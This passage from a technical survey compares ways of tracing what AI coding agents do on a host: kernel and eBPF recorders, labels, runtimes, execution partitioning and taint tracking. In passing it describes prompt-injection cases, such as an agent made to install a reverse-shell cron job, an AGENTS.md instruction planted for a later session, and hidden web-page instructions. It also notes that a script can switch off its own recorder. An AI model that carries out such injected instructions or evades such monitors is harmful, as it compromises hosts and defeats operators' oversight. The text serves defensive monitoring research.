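|---|---|
| A | A system-call record that ties the event to a process and is marked causal |
| B | A periodic snapshot of processes, also marked causal |
| C | An event that merely occurred during the session, or evidence marked non-causal |
| D | An inference, such as a link from a command to a process |
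| U | Missing or unclassified evidence |

A conclusion drawn from several edges gets the weakest of their grades. "This tool call changed report.csv" would therefore have grade D even if a system-call record showed P1 writing the file, because the step from the tool call to P1 is an inference. The grades describe only the type of evidence, not how harmful the action is, so a serious attack can have grade D.

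Wong and Chen ran negative controls, which are tests designed to provoke a wrong link. When several processes fitted, ExecWeave correctly made no link, while a variant that always chose the nearest process made false links. When they removed the true process from the record and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong process. In the worked example, this could happen if the recorder missed P1 and, in the same three seconds, a test runner that A had started earlier launched another Python program. Files written by that program would then appear to come from the call that ran fix.py.

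A simpler rule that matched only the program's path did as well as ExecWeave's full matching on these artificial cases. The tests therefore support abstaining when several processes fit, but not the more elaborate matching.

ExecWeave's portable recorder, which runs on Linux, macOS and Windows, takes snapshots at intervals, so it misses any process that starts and ends between two snapshots. Wong and Chen launched short-lived processes at random moments, 30 times for each setting.

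| Typical lifetime of the process | Interval between snapshots | Processes detected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

These gaps matter because coding agents run many short commands, such as listing a directory. The portable recorder also can't identify which process changed a file. On Linux, ExecWeave can remove both limitations for the processes it traces by using *strace*, a tool that follows a program's system calls.

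The portable recorder increased running time by a median of 408.8% on a test that normally takes 0.09 seconds, 85.2% on one that takes 1.3 seconds and 62.3% on one that takes 4.1 seconds. These tests only wrote files and started processes. An agent also waits for its model, so the percentage for a whole session would probably be lower, and the figures are not comparable with AgentSight's. Polling still added more than two seconds to the longest test and often missed short-lived processes, so it is a poor substitute for kernel events on a Linux host.

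Wong and Chen also tested ExecWeave once with a real agent framework, AutoGen, and a small local model. The graph had 60 nodes and 61 edges and correctly connected three agents to the process in which they ran. The framework supplied the process identifiers, so this test did not cover command matching.

### AgentLoupe: labels on files and sockets

AgentSight and ExecWeave look for effects close to the model's response, in time or in the process tree. But the job that the AI agent adds to the crontab runs 16 hours later, in a process that cron starts. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for this case. It attaches a label to the agent's activity and copies the label onto the kernel's objects as information moves, instead of matching events afterwards.

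It also reads model traffic through uprobes on the encryption library. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, the eBPF program gives the sending thread a new number, the *chain_id*. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

- A new process inherits its parent's label.
- Writing to a file puts the process's label on the file's inode.
- Opening or executing a file gives the file's label to the process.
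- Connecting or sending through a socket puts the label on the socket, and a process that receives through that socket takes it over.

Suppose the prompts behind events 4 and 8 have labels 17 and 21. fix.py then carries 17 and the crontab carries 21. At 02:00, cron opens the crontab and gets label 21, which P2 inherits. When P2 opens fix.py, a guard prevents the older label 17 from replacing 21, but AgentLoupe records the rejected transfer as a link between the two labels. The new report.csv and the connection the mail program uses to send it both carry 21. An operator who starts from the email can look up label 21 and read the prompt behind event 8.

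Bao and colleagues tested a hostile version of this sequence. An attacker asked the agent to install an hourly cron job that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone outside run commands on the host. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five model interactions and traced the later connection back to the interaction that had produced the script. AgentSight cannot make this link because cron and its children are outside the agent's process tree, and an hour's delay is far longer than the time window.

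In another test, one session wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents load when they start. The instruction was to run a shell command whenever the agent received an ordinary request. A later, independent session loaded the file and ran the command. The file's label connected the two sessions. When the second session received its own prompt, AgentLoupe gave it a new label and recorded the old one as related, so the sessions stayed separate. Like any edge in a provenance graph, this link shows only possible influence.

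Bao and colleagues measured mean completion times over five runs with Claude Code, and reran AgentSight on the same machine.

| Task (AgentLoupe, 2026) | No recorder | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label spreading | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a repository | 167.14 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Write code | 100.40 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compile | 23.00 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

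Compilation makes many system calls and few model calls, so its running time varies less with the model. Nearly all of its overhead comes from spreading the labels, but the total overhead is still at most 8%, which an operator could accept for most agent work.

The accuracy of the labels is less certain, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured rates of false or missing links. The labeling rules can produce both. After 02:00, cron could pass label 21 to every later job it starts, including unrelated ones. This kind of over-linking is common to all long-running processes. AgentLoupe lets the operator set an expiry time for labels to reduce it, but a limit shorter than 16 hours could also erase the genuine link to the crontab. A link would be missing if a program opened report.csv before the agent changed it and read it again afterward, because the program made no new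 call to open the file. Each label also identifies a model interaction rather than a single tool call, so two commands requested in the same response share a label.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a similar recorder that doesn't read model traffic. Every process and file has a single mark m, which is 1 if it may carry influence from the monitored agent. When information passes from u to v, the mark changes by the rule

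m(v) ← m(v) ∨ m(u),

where ∨ means "or". An operator can find out that an agent may have influenced report.csv, but not in which turn. Cui and colleagues repeated a test in which an unrelated program reads a file the agent wrote, 30 times with each of two storage methods on each of two machines, and Agent-Warden recovered the expected path every time. The overhead was 0.2% to 3.5%. In their test the delayed read came tens of seconds after the agent's work had ended. Agent-Warden's marks on files exist only in memory, and the kernel can discard them when memory runs short, so they might not last until a cron job at 02:00. A reboot clears the marks, and it would also clear AgentLoupe's labels, because eBPF keeps its tables in kernel memory.

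### Agent libOS: recording the link when the call is made

A link needs no guesswork if the software that carries out the tool call also records it. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime, a layer of software between the agent and the operating system, through which the agent's tools have to pass. Tools call typed operations such as "write this file" or "push to this Git remote". For a file write, the runtime works as follows:

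1. It opens a record for the tool call, linked to the model call that requested it.
2. It checks the agent's permissions, the limits of the current task and any approval the operator must give.
3. It saves a record of the intended write, linked to the tool call, before touching the file.
4. It writes the file.
5. It classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown, and adds links to the event and the audit record.

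The intention saved in step 3 matters if the machine crashes. If the host lost power just after sending A's push to the Git server (event 9), the runtime would find the intention after restarting and mark the outcome as unknown rather than repeat the push automatically. A log of only completed calls would have no entry for the push, even though the commit may be on the server.

Zhang calls the links structural relations among the runtime's records. They establish that a particular model call led to a particular file write through the runtime, but not why the model requested it. In 33 scripted tests, every effect that the runtime carried out had a matching audit record. This is expected when the same software performs and records the action. Scripted tests also do not show how a model would use the tools. Zhang makes no claim about the runtime's overhead.

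Like Flowcept, this runtime does not record what happens inside a shell command. If the operator lets the agent run `python fix.py`, the runtime records the command but none of P1's reads and writes. Zhang lists shells and native programs among the things that can act outside the boundary, and does not attempt provenance for the whole host. Operators also have to run their agents on this runtime, whereas AgentSight and AgentLoupe can observe an existing agent from outside.

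Ordinary agent software could close part of this gap with little extra work. A program that starts a process receives the new process's number from the kernel, so it could record that number with the tool call. It would also need to record the start time, because the kernel reuses numbers. The software could also pass an identifier down to the processes it starts. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent development kit, an application that is already recording a trace passes the trace's identifier to Claude Code through an environment variable named TRACEPARENT. Child processes normally inherit such variables, so a recorder that saved each new process's environment could link the process to the trace without matching times or names. Wong and Chen also expect propagated identifiers to replace guessing where they exist, but note that agents, tools and runtimes would all have to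 adopt them. Any such identifier is reliable only if the agent's software does not falsify it, and cron would not pass it on to a job that runs the next night.

### The four methods on the worked example

The table shows the results of applying each method's published rules to the worked example, assuming that A edits files within its own process and runs commands in new processes.

| Event | AgentSight | ExecWeave | AgentLoupe | Agent libOS |
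|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: A writes fix.py | Link from timing and file name | No link, since no new process starts | Label on fix.py | Exact, through the file tool |
| 5: A runs fix.py as P1 | Link from tree, timing and arguments | Link if P1 is the only match in the record | P1 inherits the label | Exact for the shell command |
| 7: P1 writes report.csv | Follows from the link to P1 | Follows with *strace*; snapshots don't identify the writer | Label on report.csv | Not recorded |
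| 8: A edits the crontab | Link from timing and file name | No link | Label on the crontab | Exact, through the file tool |
| 9: A pushes a commit | Link from tree, timing and arguments | Link if only one process fits | Label on the socket | Exact, with the outcome |
| 10–12: cron's run and the email | Outside the process tree | Outside the time window | Label carries over | Not recorded |

AgentLoupe is the only one of the four that covers every row, but an operator with a whole-system provenance graph does not need a cross-layer link for the last row, because forward tracking from the crontab already reaches the email. The graph does not show which turn led to event 8. A link based on AgentSight's timing and file name, or on a runtime that recorded the edit, would supply it. AgentSight misses the cron job because, by design, it discards events outside the agent's process tree.

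Labels are available as soon as an event occurs, without a search through stored history. But each object holds only one current label, so if a later turn rewrites fix.py, the new label replaces the old one and the operator has to go back to AgentLoupe's log to find the earlier turn. A versioned graph records both turns. It also preserves mistakes, so if the link at event 8 points to the wrong turn, a search will attribute the nightly run, the new report and the email to that turn as well.

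## Dependency explosion in long-running agent processes

A cross-layer link can identify which turn wrote a file, but not which of the agent's earlier inputs could have influenced that write. The kernel cannot follow data through a process's memory, so a provenance graph built only from kernel records has to treat every write as dependent on everything the same process read earlier. When a process runs for a long time and handles many unrelated inputs, most of these dependencies are false. This problem is called dependency explosion.

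In *Lprov*, Wang, Kwon and colleagues (2018) give the example of a user who visits ten websites in Firefox and downloads malware from one of them. A backward search from the malware returns all ten sites.

### A worked count

Suppose an agent process makes 50 writes and reads four new files before each one. The first write depends on 4 reads, the second on 8, and the last on 200. The total is

4 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 4 × (50 × 51)/2 = 5,100.

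If each group of four reads could influence only the next write, the total would be 50 × 4 = 200. With n writes and r new reads before each, the two totals are r·n(n + 1)/2 and r·n. Their ratio is (n + 1)/2, or 25.5 here, so doubling the session length roughly doubles this ratio.

The graph stores 250 edges, one for each read and write. The 5,100 dependencies between reads and writes appear only when someone searches it. A backward search from the last write returns all 200 reads, and a forward search from the first file read returns all 50 writes. If another long-running process then reads one of the 50 written files, the forward search also returns everything that process writes afterwards.

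The example represents a long session. In bug-fixing tasks that *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) examined, an agent visited an average of 6.5 distinct files per episode. The kernel would count more files than the agent chose to open, because the process also loads libraries, settings and its own saved state.

### Execution partitioning

Execution partitioning splits a long-running process into smaller units of work and links each output only to the inputs of its own unit. Lee, Zhang and Xu presented one such system, BEEP, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013). BEEP treats each pass through a program's main loop as a unit. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running Linux programs, including web servers, browsers and text editors, and found that all had a loop that repeatedly takes an event and handles it.

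BEEP works on compiled programs, so it has to find these loops without the source code. It records ordinary runs of the program and looks for loops near the top level that make system calls for input or output. It then modifies the program to issue a specially formed system call at the start of each pass through one of these loops. Linux Audit logs these markers along with the program's other system calls.

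Units can depend on each other. In the Apache web server, one thread accepts a connection and puts the request in a queue, and another thread removes and handles it. Splitting the two threads into units without linking those units would separate the response from the connection that caused it. BEEP therefore also records certain memory writes and reads to connect the unit that added the request to the unit that removed it.

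BEEP can't record every piece of shared memory, though. Apache's units also update a common log buffer, and following that buffer would connect every request to every other. BEEP therefore treats an instruction as a possible link if it accesses a different object in each unit, as with the queued requests, and ignores it if it accesses the same object in several units, as with the log buffer.

In one test, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes, and one of the emails led to a Trojan. The ordinary audit graph had 354 edges. BEEP's had 23 and identified the phishing email. An older method that split processes at each network read reduced the graph to 145 edges but also removed the path to that email.

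### Larger units and application logs

Ma, Zhang and Xu (2016), in *ProTracer*, used BEEP's units but reduced what the recorder has to store. ProTracer alternates between logging events and taint tracking, which here means keeping a set of sources for each unit and file. If a browser unit receives data from socket0 and writes a file, the browser's set gains socket0 and the file inherits the set:

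T[browser] = T[browser] ∪ {socket0}, then T[file] = T[browser].

In the example count, an agent treated as a single unit would have 4 sources in its set at its first write and 200 at its last. Tracking sets saves log space, but the sets are only as precise as the units.

Loop passes can also be too small to be useful. Scrolling a page in Firefox creates many units, and downloading one file with the Transmission file-sharing program creates thousands. *MPI* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2017) lets a developer define units by task instead, such as a browser tab or an open file. The developer marks the variable that shows which task is current and the field that identifies the task. Further annotations mark channels between tasks, such as an editor's clipboard, and jobs that a task hands to other threads. A compiler adds code that reports each switch between tasks. Firefox, with about 8 million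 lines of code, needed 36 annotations.

Annotations also avoid some of the problems with BEEP's test runs. When Ma and colleagues prepared BEEP to trace Firefox, their test runs never used the "Go back" button, and a chain of visited pages later broke at that point. However, MPI needs the program's source code, and without it MPI treats the whole process as one unit.

Another option is to use messages that applications already write to their logs. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) analyses a compiled program to model when it writes log messages. It then intercepts the messages at runtime and attaches them to the provenance graph, where they help to separate one piece of work from the next. This requires no test runs or changes by the developer, but it can only use the logging that the program already does. *ProPatrol* (2018) instead learns which sequences of system calls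 accompany an activity such as opening an email and uses those sequences as boundaries.

Each system's developers reported the results below, except for the ProTracer figures, which come from the MPI tests. The workloads differed, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Method | Unit | Accuracy result | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEP (2013) | One pass through an event loop | For 100 files, backward searches returned an average of 67 edges instead of 786 | Under 1.4% in time; 12.28% more log data on average |
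| ProTracer (2016) | BEEP's units | Same units as BEEP | 593 MB of log data for Firefox, or 229 MB with MPI's units |
| MPI (2017) | A task chosen by the developer | Correct root cause in 13 attack cases, with 25% as many units as BEEP | Under 1% in time for most programs; 18.2% more log data for Firefox, against 42.2% for BEEP |
| ProPatrol (2018) | A user activity, such as visiting a website | Correct unit in all five attack scenarios | Under 2% in time |
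| OmegaLog (2020) | Work separated by application log messages | Concise graphs in attack scenarios; no error rate in the published summary | 12% in time on average |

None of these tests measured how often partitioning removes a real dependency in everyday use. Testing on a few attacks with known causes shows only whether partitioning preserves the path to each cause.

Dependency explosion also remains a problem in production. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 security alerts at a large internet company and identified it as one of the main reasons investigations failed, along with missing log data. They also tested DepImpact, a tool that discards weak dependencies, on 50 cases with complete logs. It found the attacker's entry point in every case, but their totals imply that it also reported a wrong one in at least 41. SherAgent uses a language model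 to choose up to three events to follow after each search. This suits an investigator looking for one entry point, but it's less suitable for finding everything an AI agent changed, because each discarded event could lead to another change.

### Is a turn a valid unit?

Splitting a process into units reduces dependency explosion because the units handle mostly independent inputs, with recorded links for the exceptions. For an AI agent, a turn seems a natural unit, since it is one pass through the agent's main loop and the agent's software already tracks where each turn begins, so the boundaries can be found without program analysis. Whether turns handle mostly independent inputs depends on which process does the work.

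When a tool call starts its own process, that process forms a separate unit. BEEP divides the remote-login server sshd in the same way, treating the child process that sshd starts for each connection as one unit. In the worked example, P1 runs a single script and exits. If 50 such processes each read four files and made one write, their own reads would account for only 200 dependencies.

A long-running tool process, such as a shell the agent keeps open for the whole session or a development server it leaves running, can also accumulate unrelated inputs. For Bash, MPI makes each command a unit, and the same division would suit an agent's persistent shell. This division would not separate commands that share state, such as one that sets a variable and another that reads it.

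The kernel's record of a child process's exit can also lead to false dependencies. When a child ends, Agent-Warden, the recorder by Cui and colleagues, adds an edge from the child to its parent, even without evidence that data passed between them. This is usually right for a command whose output the agent reads. If the child is a background process whose output nobody collects, the edge would falsely link its inputs to the agent's later actions.

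The agent process itself does not divide by turn, because the context window carries earlier inputs into later turns. When the model requests the fiftieth write, its input can still include the results of the first four reads. Let R_j be the set of reads in turn j. If nothing has left the context window, the possible inputs to the write in turn k are

D(k) = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R_k.

With four new reads per turn, D(k) has 4k members, and the total over 50 turns is again 5,100. The same applies to writes by a tool's process, because the model chose the command with those inputs in its context window.

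These dependencies differ from the false ones in the Firefox example because all the reads could have influenced the write. A page in one browser tab normally has no role in a download from another, but the model receives all the text in its context window each time it responds. A partition that keeps only 200 dependencies therefore leaves out 4,900 possible ones. Some of the text may have had no effect, but deciding which parts mattered requires other evidence.

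In the worked example, A fetches a web page in one turn and writes fix.py in a later one. If hidden instructions in the page changed the script, splitting the process by turn would remove the link the operator most needs, from the page to the script.

Evidence from coding agents also suggests that turns depend on each other. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, a method that predicted the next file from paths in earlier output chose among a median of 3.46 effective candidates, compared with thousands for a method that ranked the whole repository. In the study's main version, the first method used only the most recent output, so the file an agent opens in one turn is often one that appeared in the turn before.

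BEEP's rule for memory would probably miss this connection. BEEP ignores an object that the same instruction accesses in several units, because such objects are usually log buffers or statistics. An agent's software typically keeps the conversation in one list and reads it in every turn, and that list is the main route by which one turn affects another.

Inputs read before the loop begins raise a similar problem. Wang and colleagues note that BEEP does not link its units to libraries that a program loads at startup, because loading happens outside the loop. An agent may also read its standing instructions at startup. A recorder that applied loop units strictly would not connect those instructions to any write, even though the model receives them on every call.

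A better unit for the agent process is the period between one clearing of its context window and the next. Within that period, the agent's log can list which tool results each prompt contains, so investigators can ignore kernel reads that never reached the model, such as those for a font or a security certificate. But a program can report its own boundaries incorrectly, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent provenance, found that the descriptions it reviewed did not establish tamper-evident traces.

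### When the context changes

Long sessions can exceed the context window, so agent software drops or compresses old text. It can also divide work among sub-agents or save notes for later. The table recalculates the worked count for these methods. The first column of numbers counts only what is in the context window when the model requests a write. A summary or notes file counts as one input. The second also counts everything that could have influenced those inputs.

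| Arrangement | Directly in the context window | Including indirect influence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for 50 turns | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Keep only the last 10 turns | 1,820 | 5,100 |
| Summarise the first 25 turns, then continue | 2,625 | 5,100 |
| Empty the context after 25 turns | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Five independent sub-agents, 10 writes each | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Two 50-write sessions linked by a memory file | 10,250 | 20,200 |

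Truncation removes the oldest text from the context. With a limit of 10 turns, each write from the tenth onwards has 40 reads directly in its context. But the model's own responses also stay in the context for a while, and each can carry information from the one before. Suppose the agent reads a naming rule in turn 1 and uses it to name a file in turn 8. The rule leaves the context after turn 10, but the file name is still there in turn 15 and may influence the next file name. A search limited to the current context window would miss the rule's influence.

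**Summarising** replaces many inputs with one shorter text. In the example, the summary could depend on all of the first 100 reads, and each of the last 25 writes could depend on the summary. The number of possible dependencies therefore stays at 5,100, even though the summary may have omitted most of what the agent read. The recorder should save the summary as a separate entity linked to the text it replaced. An operator who suspects a particular web page can then check whether anything from it appears in the summary. If nothing does, the page is less likely to have directly influenced later writes, but it could still have affected how the model described something else.

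Sub-agents reduce the count if each starts with a fresh context and receives nothing from the others. A sub-agent that makes four new reads before each of ten writes has 220 possible dependencies, so five sub-agents have 1,100. Anything the main agent read before writing their instructions adds to this total. If the sub-agents run one after another and the main agent uses each report to instruct the next, information can pass along the whole chain, and the possible total returns to 5,100. Wong and Chen note that sub-agents may share a process with the main agent. In that case, the lower count depends on an agent-level record of which context each sub-agent received.

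Memory files can carry dependencies from one session to the next. Two separate sessions of 50 writes each have 10,200 possible dependencies in total. If the first session saves notes based on its 200 reads and the second loads them at the start, each of the second session's 50 writes could also depend on those 200 reads. This adds 10,000 possible dependencies, for a total of 20,200, the same as in one continuous session of 100 writes.

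The BEEP paper reports a comparable effect with a shell's history file. An attacker had altered the file, and every later Bash session read it on startup. A forward search through the ordinary audit graph returned 348 processes and 512 files, while BEEP's graph contained four processes and one file. BEEP could drop the other links because loading the history did not affect the commands the user later ran. The same reasoning would be unsafe for an agent's memory file, since loading it puts the text into the model's input.

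The kernel records when one session writes a memory file and a later session reads it, so the graph connects the two sessions. But a file with 30 notes from different sessions is one node, so reading one note links the new session to the sources of all 30. Saving each note separately, with a link to the turn that wrote it, would reduce these false dependencies. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in AI agents, describes the discipline of tracing such information as far from settled.

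### Per-interaction labels as a compromise

With labels such as those in AgentLoupe, an operator can stop at the label to find the request behind a write, or follow the recorded links between labels to look for earlier influence.

With one label per turn, a trace that stops at the label returns the 200 dependencies that exist if turns are independent, and a trace that follows every link returns all 5,100. In practice, a label may cover more than one turn. In the cron test by Bao and colleagues, for example, five model interactions belonged to a single chain. If each label covered ten turns of the worked session, 1,100 dependencies would fall within the labels, and the rest would be reachable through the links between them.

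Labels do not remove the risk of dependency explosion, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. They also do not show which inputs in a prompt influenced the response, or what carried over from one label's activity to the next.

This limits forward tracking from a suspicious input. Suppose the agent read a malicious web page just before the third write, and the page's text stayed in the context for the rest of the session. Forward tracking returns one write if it stops at the label for that turn and 48 if it follows the links, and the labels provide no basis for excluding any of the 48.

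## Following data inside a process: script-level capture and information-flow tracking

The processes that an AI agent starts are easier to examine than the model itself because they are ordinary programs, and tools can record the internal steps that the kernel's record leaves out. In the worked example, the graph shows that P1 read sales.csv (event 6) and wrote report.csv (event 7), and that a mail program sent the report off the host the next day. Suppose the columns of sales.csv are region, amount, status and customer email address. The operator needs to know whether any of those addresses left with the report, but the graph alone doesn't show this.

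Suppose also that fix.py contains this code:

```
1  import pandas as pd
2  sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
3  paid = sales[sales["status"] == "paid"]
4  totals = paid.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
5  if len(paid) < len(sales):
6      title = "Paid orders only"
7  else:
8      title = "All orders"
9  with open("report.csv", "w") as out:
10     out.write(title + "\n" + totals.to_csv())
```

The script keeps the paid orders, adds up their amounts for each region and writes the totals under a title. Regions and amounts reach the report. Statuses determine which orders are counted and which title the script prints, though they don't appear in the report. The email addresses don't affect the report.

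### Recording a script as it runs

Murta, Braganholo and colleagues (2014), in *noWorkflow*, introduced a tool that records a Python script's run without any change to the script. The operator types `now run fix.py` instead of `python fix.py`. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2017) describe a later version in *noWorkflow: a Tool for Collecting, Analyzing, and Managing Provenance from Python Scripts*. It works as follows:

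1. Before the run, it parses the script into a syntax tree, a structured form of the code, and stores the function definitions, calls and global variables.
2. It saves details of the environment, including the Python version, the environment variables and the version of every library the script depends on.
3. During the run, it records each function call with its arguments, return value and duration. It also copies each file the script accesses, before and after the access, and names each copy after a hash of its contents.

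Those copies would preserve last week's report.csv, which a kernel recorder doesn't keep. The hashes could also link the script's record to file versions in a provenance graph. The record needs protection because it includes environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys.

By default, noWorkflow uses Python's profiler, a hook that the interpreter calls when a function starts or returns. A finer mode adds a tracer, which runs at each line and records the values of variables and the dependencies between them. For the line `months = np.arange(12) + 1`, the default mode records that *arange* returned 0 to 11, and the finer mode also records that *months* contains 1 to 12. For fix.py, the finer mode should connect sales.csv to report.csv through the variables *sales*, *paid* and *totals*.

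Other tools do not use the interpreter's hooks. *Anteater* (2019) rewrites the syntax tree before the script runs, turning `x = 2 * f()` into `tempF = f()` followed by `x = 2 * tempF`, so that it can save the result of *f*. The tool in *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) wraps tables from pandas, the library fix.py uses, so that their methods record provenance.

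Tools can also work on individual columns or cells. Vamsa, according to Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed (2026), in *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation*, analyses a data-science script without running it and finds which columns went into a trained model. Zhao and Krishnan (2025), in *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy*, attach to every cell of an array a list of the cells it came from. When an operation combines cells a and b into c, the rule is

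parents(c) = parents(a) ∪ parents(b).

A regional total would then list the amounts that went into it. In 2025 tests of the prototype, operations on individual cells ran up to 5 times slower, and sums along an axis up to 44 times slower. But the added time was less than 50 seconds for about 100 million cells, so the delay for a sales file with a few thousand rows would be small. The prototype covers only NumPy arrays, so it would not handle the pandas table in fix.py as it stands.

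The overhead of whole-script capture is less clear. Abramyan and colleagues note that noWorkflow's developers describe it as light but give no figure. For short scripts, most of the overhead may come from starting the recorder. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, reports 0.41 to 0.55 milliseconds per intercepted library call, but a fixed overhead of 4.56 seconds per run for full capture. An agent that ran 100 short scripts would spend nearly eight minutes on that fixed overhead. With lighter hooks, a script that does nothing finished in a median of 168.8 milliseconds.

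### Scripts that an AI agent writes

Scripts from an AI agent suit this kind of capture. The agent has just written the source, so there is a copy in the agent's log and on disk. Runs are usually short, so the record stays small. The operator also controls the software that launches the script and can replace the Python command there without involving the model.

We can answer some questions by reading the source alone. No line of fix.py names the email column, and line 4 selects only the amounts, grouped by region. But column names are not a reliable guide in general, because a script can output a column without naming it. If fix.py had ended with `paid.to_csv("report.csv")` instead, the report would have contained every email address.

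Compiled libraries are the largest gap in a script-level record. *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* (2020) describes a program-analysis system that stopped using Python's trace function because that function cannot trace built-in functions or extensions written in C. Much of the computation for line 4 happens in such an extension, so the record contains the call and its result but not how each row contributed. Abramyan and colleagues similarly note that noWorkflow represents a call that performs thousands of calculations as one node.

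The record also leaves out what happens outside the script. By default, noWorkflow covers only the main script, and it records the functions that access a network or database but not the traffic. If fix.py ran the *sort* command, the recorder would log the call, but only the kernel's record would show which files *sort* opened. A pipeline that joined Python, a shell command and a JavaScript tool would need a recorder for each.

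In the worked example, the record would also miss all of the second day. cron runs fix.py with the ordinary Python command (event 10), so no recorder starts unless the operator has changed how Python starts on the whole host. This kind of recorder is also not tamper-resistant, because it runs inside the process it records and a script can switch off Python's tracing with a single call.

### Labels on bytes and registers

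Dynamic information-flow tracking, or taint tracking, keeps a set of labels T(x) for each byte of memory or register x (a register is a small storage slot inside the processor) while a program runs. Whenever an instruction moves or combines data, the tracker updates the labels.

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read bytes from file f into b | T(b) = {f} |
| Copy a to c | T(c) = T(a) |
| Compute c from a and b | T(c) = T(a) ∪ T(b) |
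| Set c to a constant | T(c) = ∅ |
| Write b to file g | g depends on everything in T(b) |

In fix.py, a regional total starts at zero with no labels. Each time the script adds an amount, the total gains that amount's labels, and the write on line 10 passes them to report.csv. With one label per file, the tracker reports only that something from sales.csv reached the report. To rule out the email addresses as a source, it needs a separate label for each position in the file, so that an analyst can match positions to columns. This takes more memory, because one total can then carry thousands of labels.

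This method works on compiled programs, so it covers C extensions, the *sort* command and programs without source code. It is slow because each program instruction needs extra instructions to update labels. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2017) report in *Rain* that earlier instruction-level systems slowed programs by 4 to 20 times, and that the fastest design they knew of slowed them by 2.7 times. The compilation task in the AgentSight tests, which took 92 seconds without a recorder, would take between 6 and 31 minutes at a slowdown of 4 to 20 times.

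### Implicit flows

The rules in the table don't track the status column's influence on the title. Lines 6 and 8 set *title* to a constant, so it has no labels, yet anyone who reads "Paid orders only" learns that at least one order was unpaid. This is an implicit flow, because the information passed through the choice of branch. The filter on line 3 can hide the same kind of influence, because the statuses determine which amounts are added to the total but are not themselves added.

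A tracker can add the labels of a condition to every value that the program sets inside the branch. This rule links *title* to the statuses, but it can also create false links. To split sales.csv into columns, the program has to check whether each character is a comma, including the characters in the email addresses. If every check counts as an influence, much of what the program does afterwards counts as depending on the addresses, and the tracker wrongly marks them as having reached the report. Researchers call this error over-tainting, and they call missing a real link under-tainting.

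Even the branch rule misses some implicit flows. Suppose the script first set *title* to "All orders" and changed it only if it found an unpaid order. When every order is paid, the branch doesn't run, so the tracker adds no label, even though the title still depends on the statuses.

Script-level recorders have the same weakness. *Improving Data Scientist Efficiency with Provenance* (Hu, Joung and colleagues, 2020) describes ProvBuild, a debugging tool that uses noWorkflow's record to rerun only the parts of a script that an edit affects. The researchers found that the record contained only the branch that ran and missed the dependence of a running total on the loop variable that controlled it. ProvBuild therefore also analyses the source and includes every branch of a relevant condition. An operator could analyse a short script from an AI agent in the same way.

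### RAIN: record first, track later

Ji and colleagues avoided most of the slowdown by tracking only after an investigator asks a question. Their system, RAIN, has four steps:

1. While programs run, a kernel module logs their system calls. RAIN also saves whatever could make a second run differ, such as data from files and the network, random numbers and the order in which threads took turns.
2. An investigator chooses a starting point, such as a suspicious server. RAIN searches the ordinary provenance graph backwards or forwards from there, or between two points.
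3. It rules out any pair of files for which the process wrote the output before it read the input.
4. It replays the remaining processes on another machine with labels switched on, starting at the relevant read and stopping at the relevant write. It keeps a dependency if at least one labelled byte arrives.

An operator could therefore replay P1 weeks later with the exact sales figures it read, even if someone had since changed sales.csv. In principle, the operator could also replay the AI agent's own process without contacting the model provider, because the log includes the model's responses.

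One of the 2017 tests was based on a real attack in which a malicious Firefox add-on stole documents. The three-hour record had 135,474 edges and showed the browser reading several files before it contacted the attacker. RAIN found that only one of those files had reached the attacker's server.

Ji and colleagues ran 15 queries over five attack scenarios. Assuming that each output depended on all earlier inputs produced false dependency rates of 29.3% to 90.5%. RAIN reduced the rate to zero in 13 of the 15 queries. In the other two, it was 23.4% and 13.0% because of over-tainting from the branch rule. These rates do not count real dependencies that the tracking missed.

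RAIN's recording slowed processor-heavy benchmarks by 3.22% on average, and programs that read and wrote a lot of data by up to 50%. A desktop produced 2.5 to 4 GB of data a day. Compiling a C library produced 740 MB of records for about 235 MB of output, so a coding agent that builds software often would probably produce more per day than the desktop. RAIN replayed only about 5.8% of the candidate groups of processes, and finding how two points were connected took 6 to 51 minutes. The prototype ran on a 32-bit version of Ubuntu from 2012, so an operator could not simply install it on a current host.

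### PalanTír: rebuilding a run from processor traces

Zeng, Zhang and Liang (2022) object in *PalanTír* that record-and-replay systems need modified software and tend to slow down programs with many threads, though RAIN's average slowdown was only 5.35% on a four-core test. PalanTír instead uses Intel Processor Trace, a hardware feature that records which way a program went at each branch. Instructions between branches run in a fixed order, so PalanTír can reconstruct every instruction that ran from this record and a copy of the program's code. The trace doesn't include the data, so PalanTír has to infer which memory each instruction used.

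To save time, PalanTír analyses each program once in advance. It summarises how labels move through every basic block, a run of instructions with no branch in the middle. Consider three instructions, simplified from an example by Zeng and colleagues: copy register *rbp* to *rbx*, put the sum of *rbx* and *rsi* in *rax*, then add *rcx* to *rbx*. The summary is

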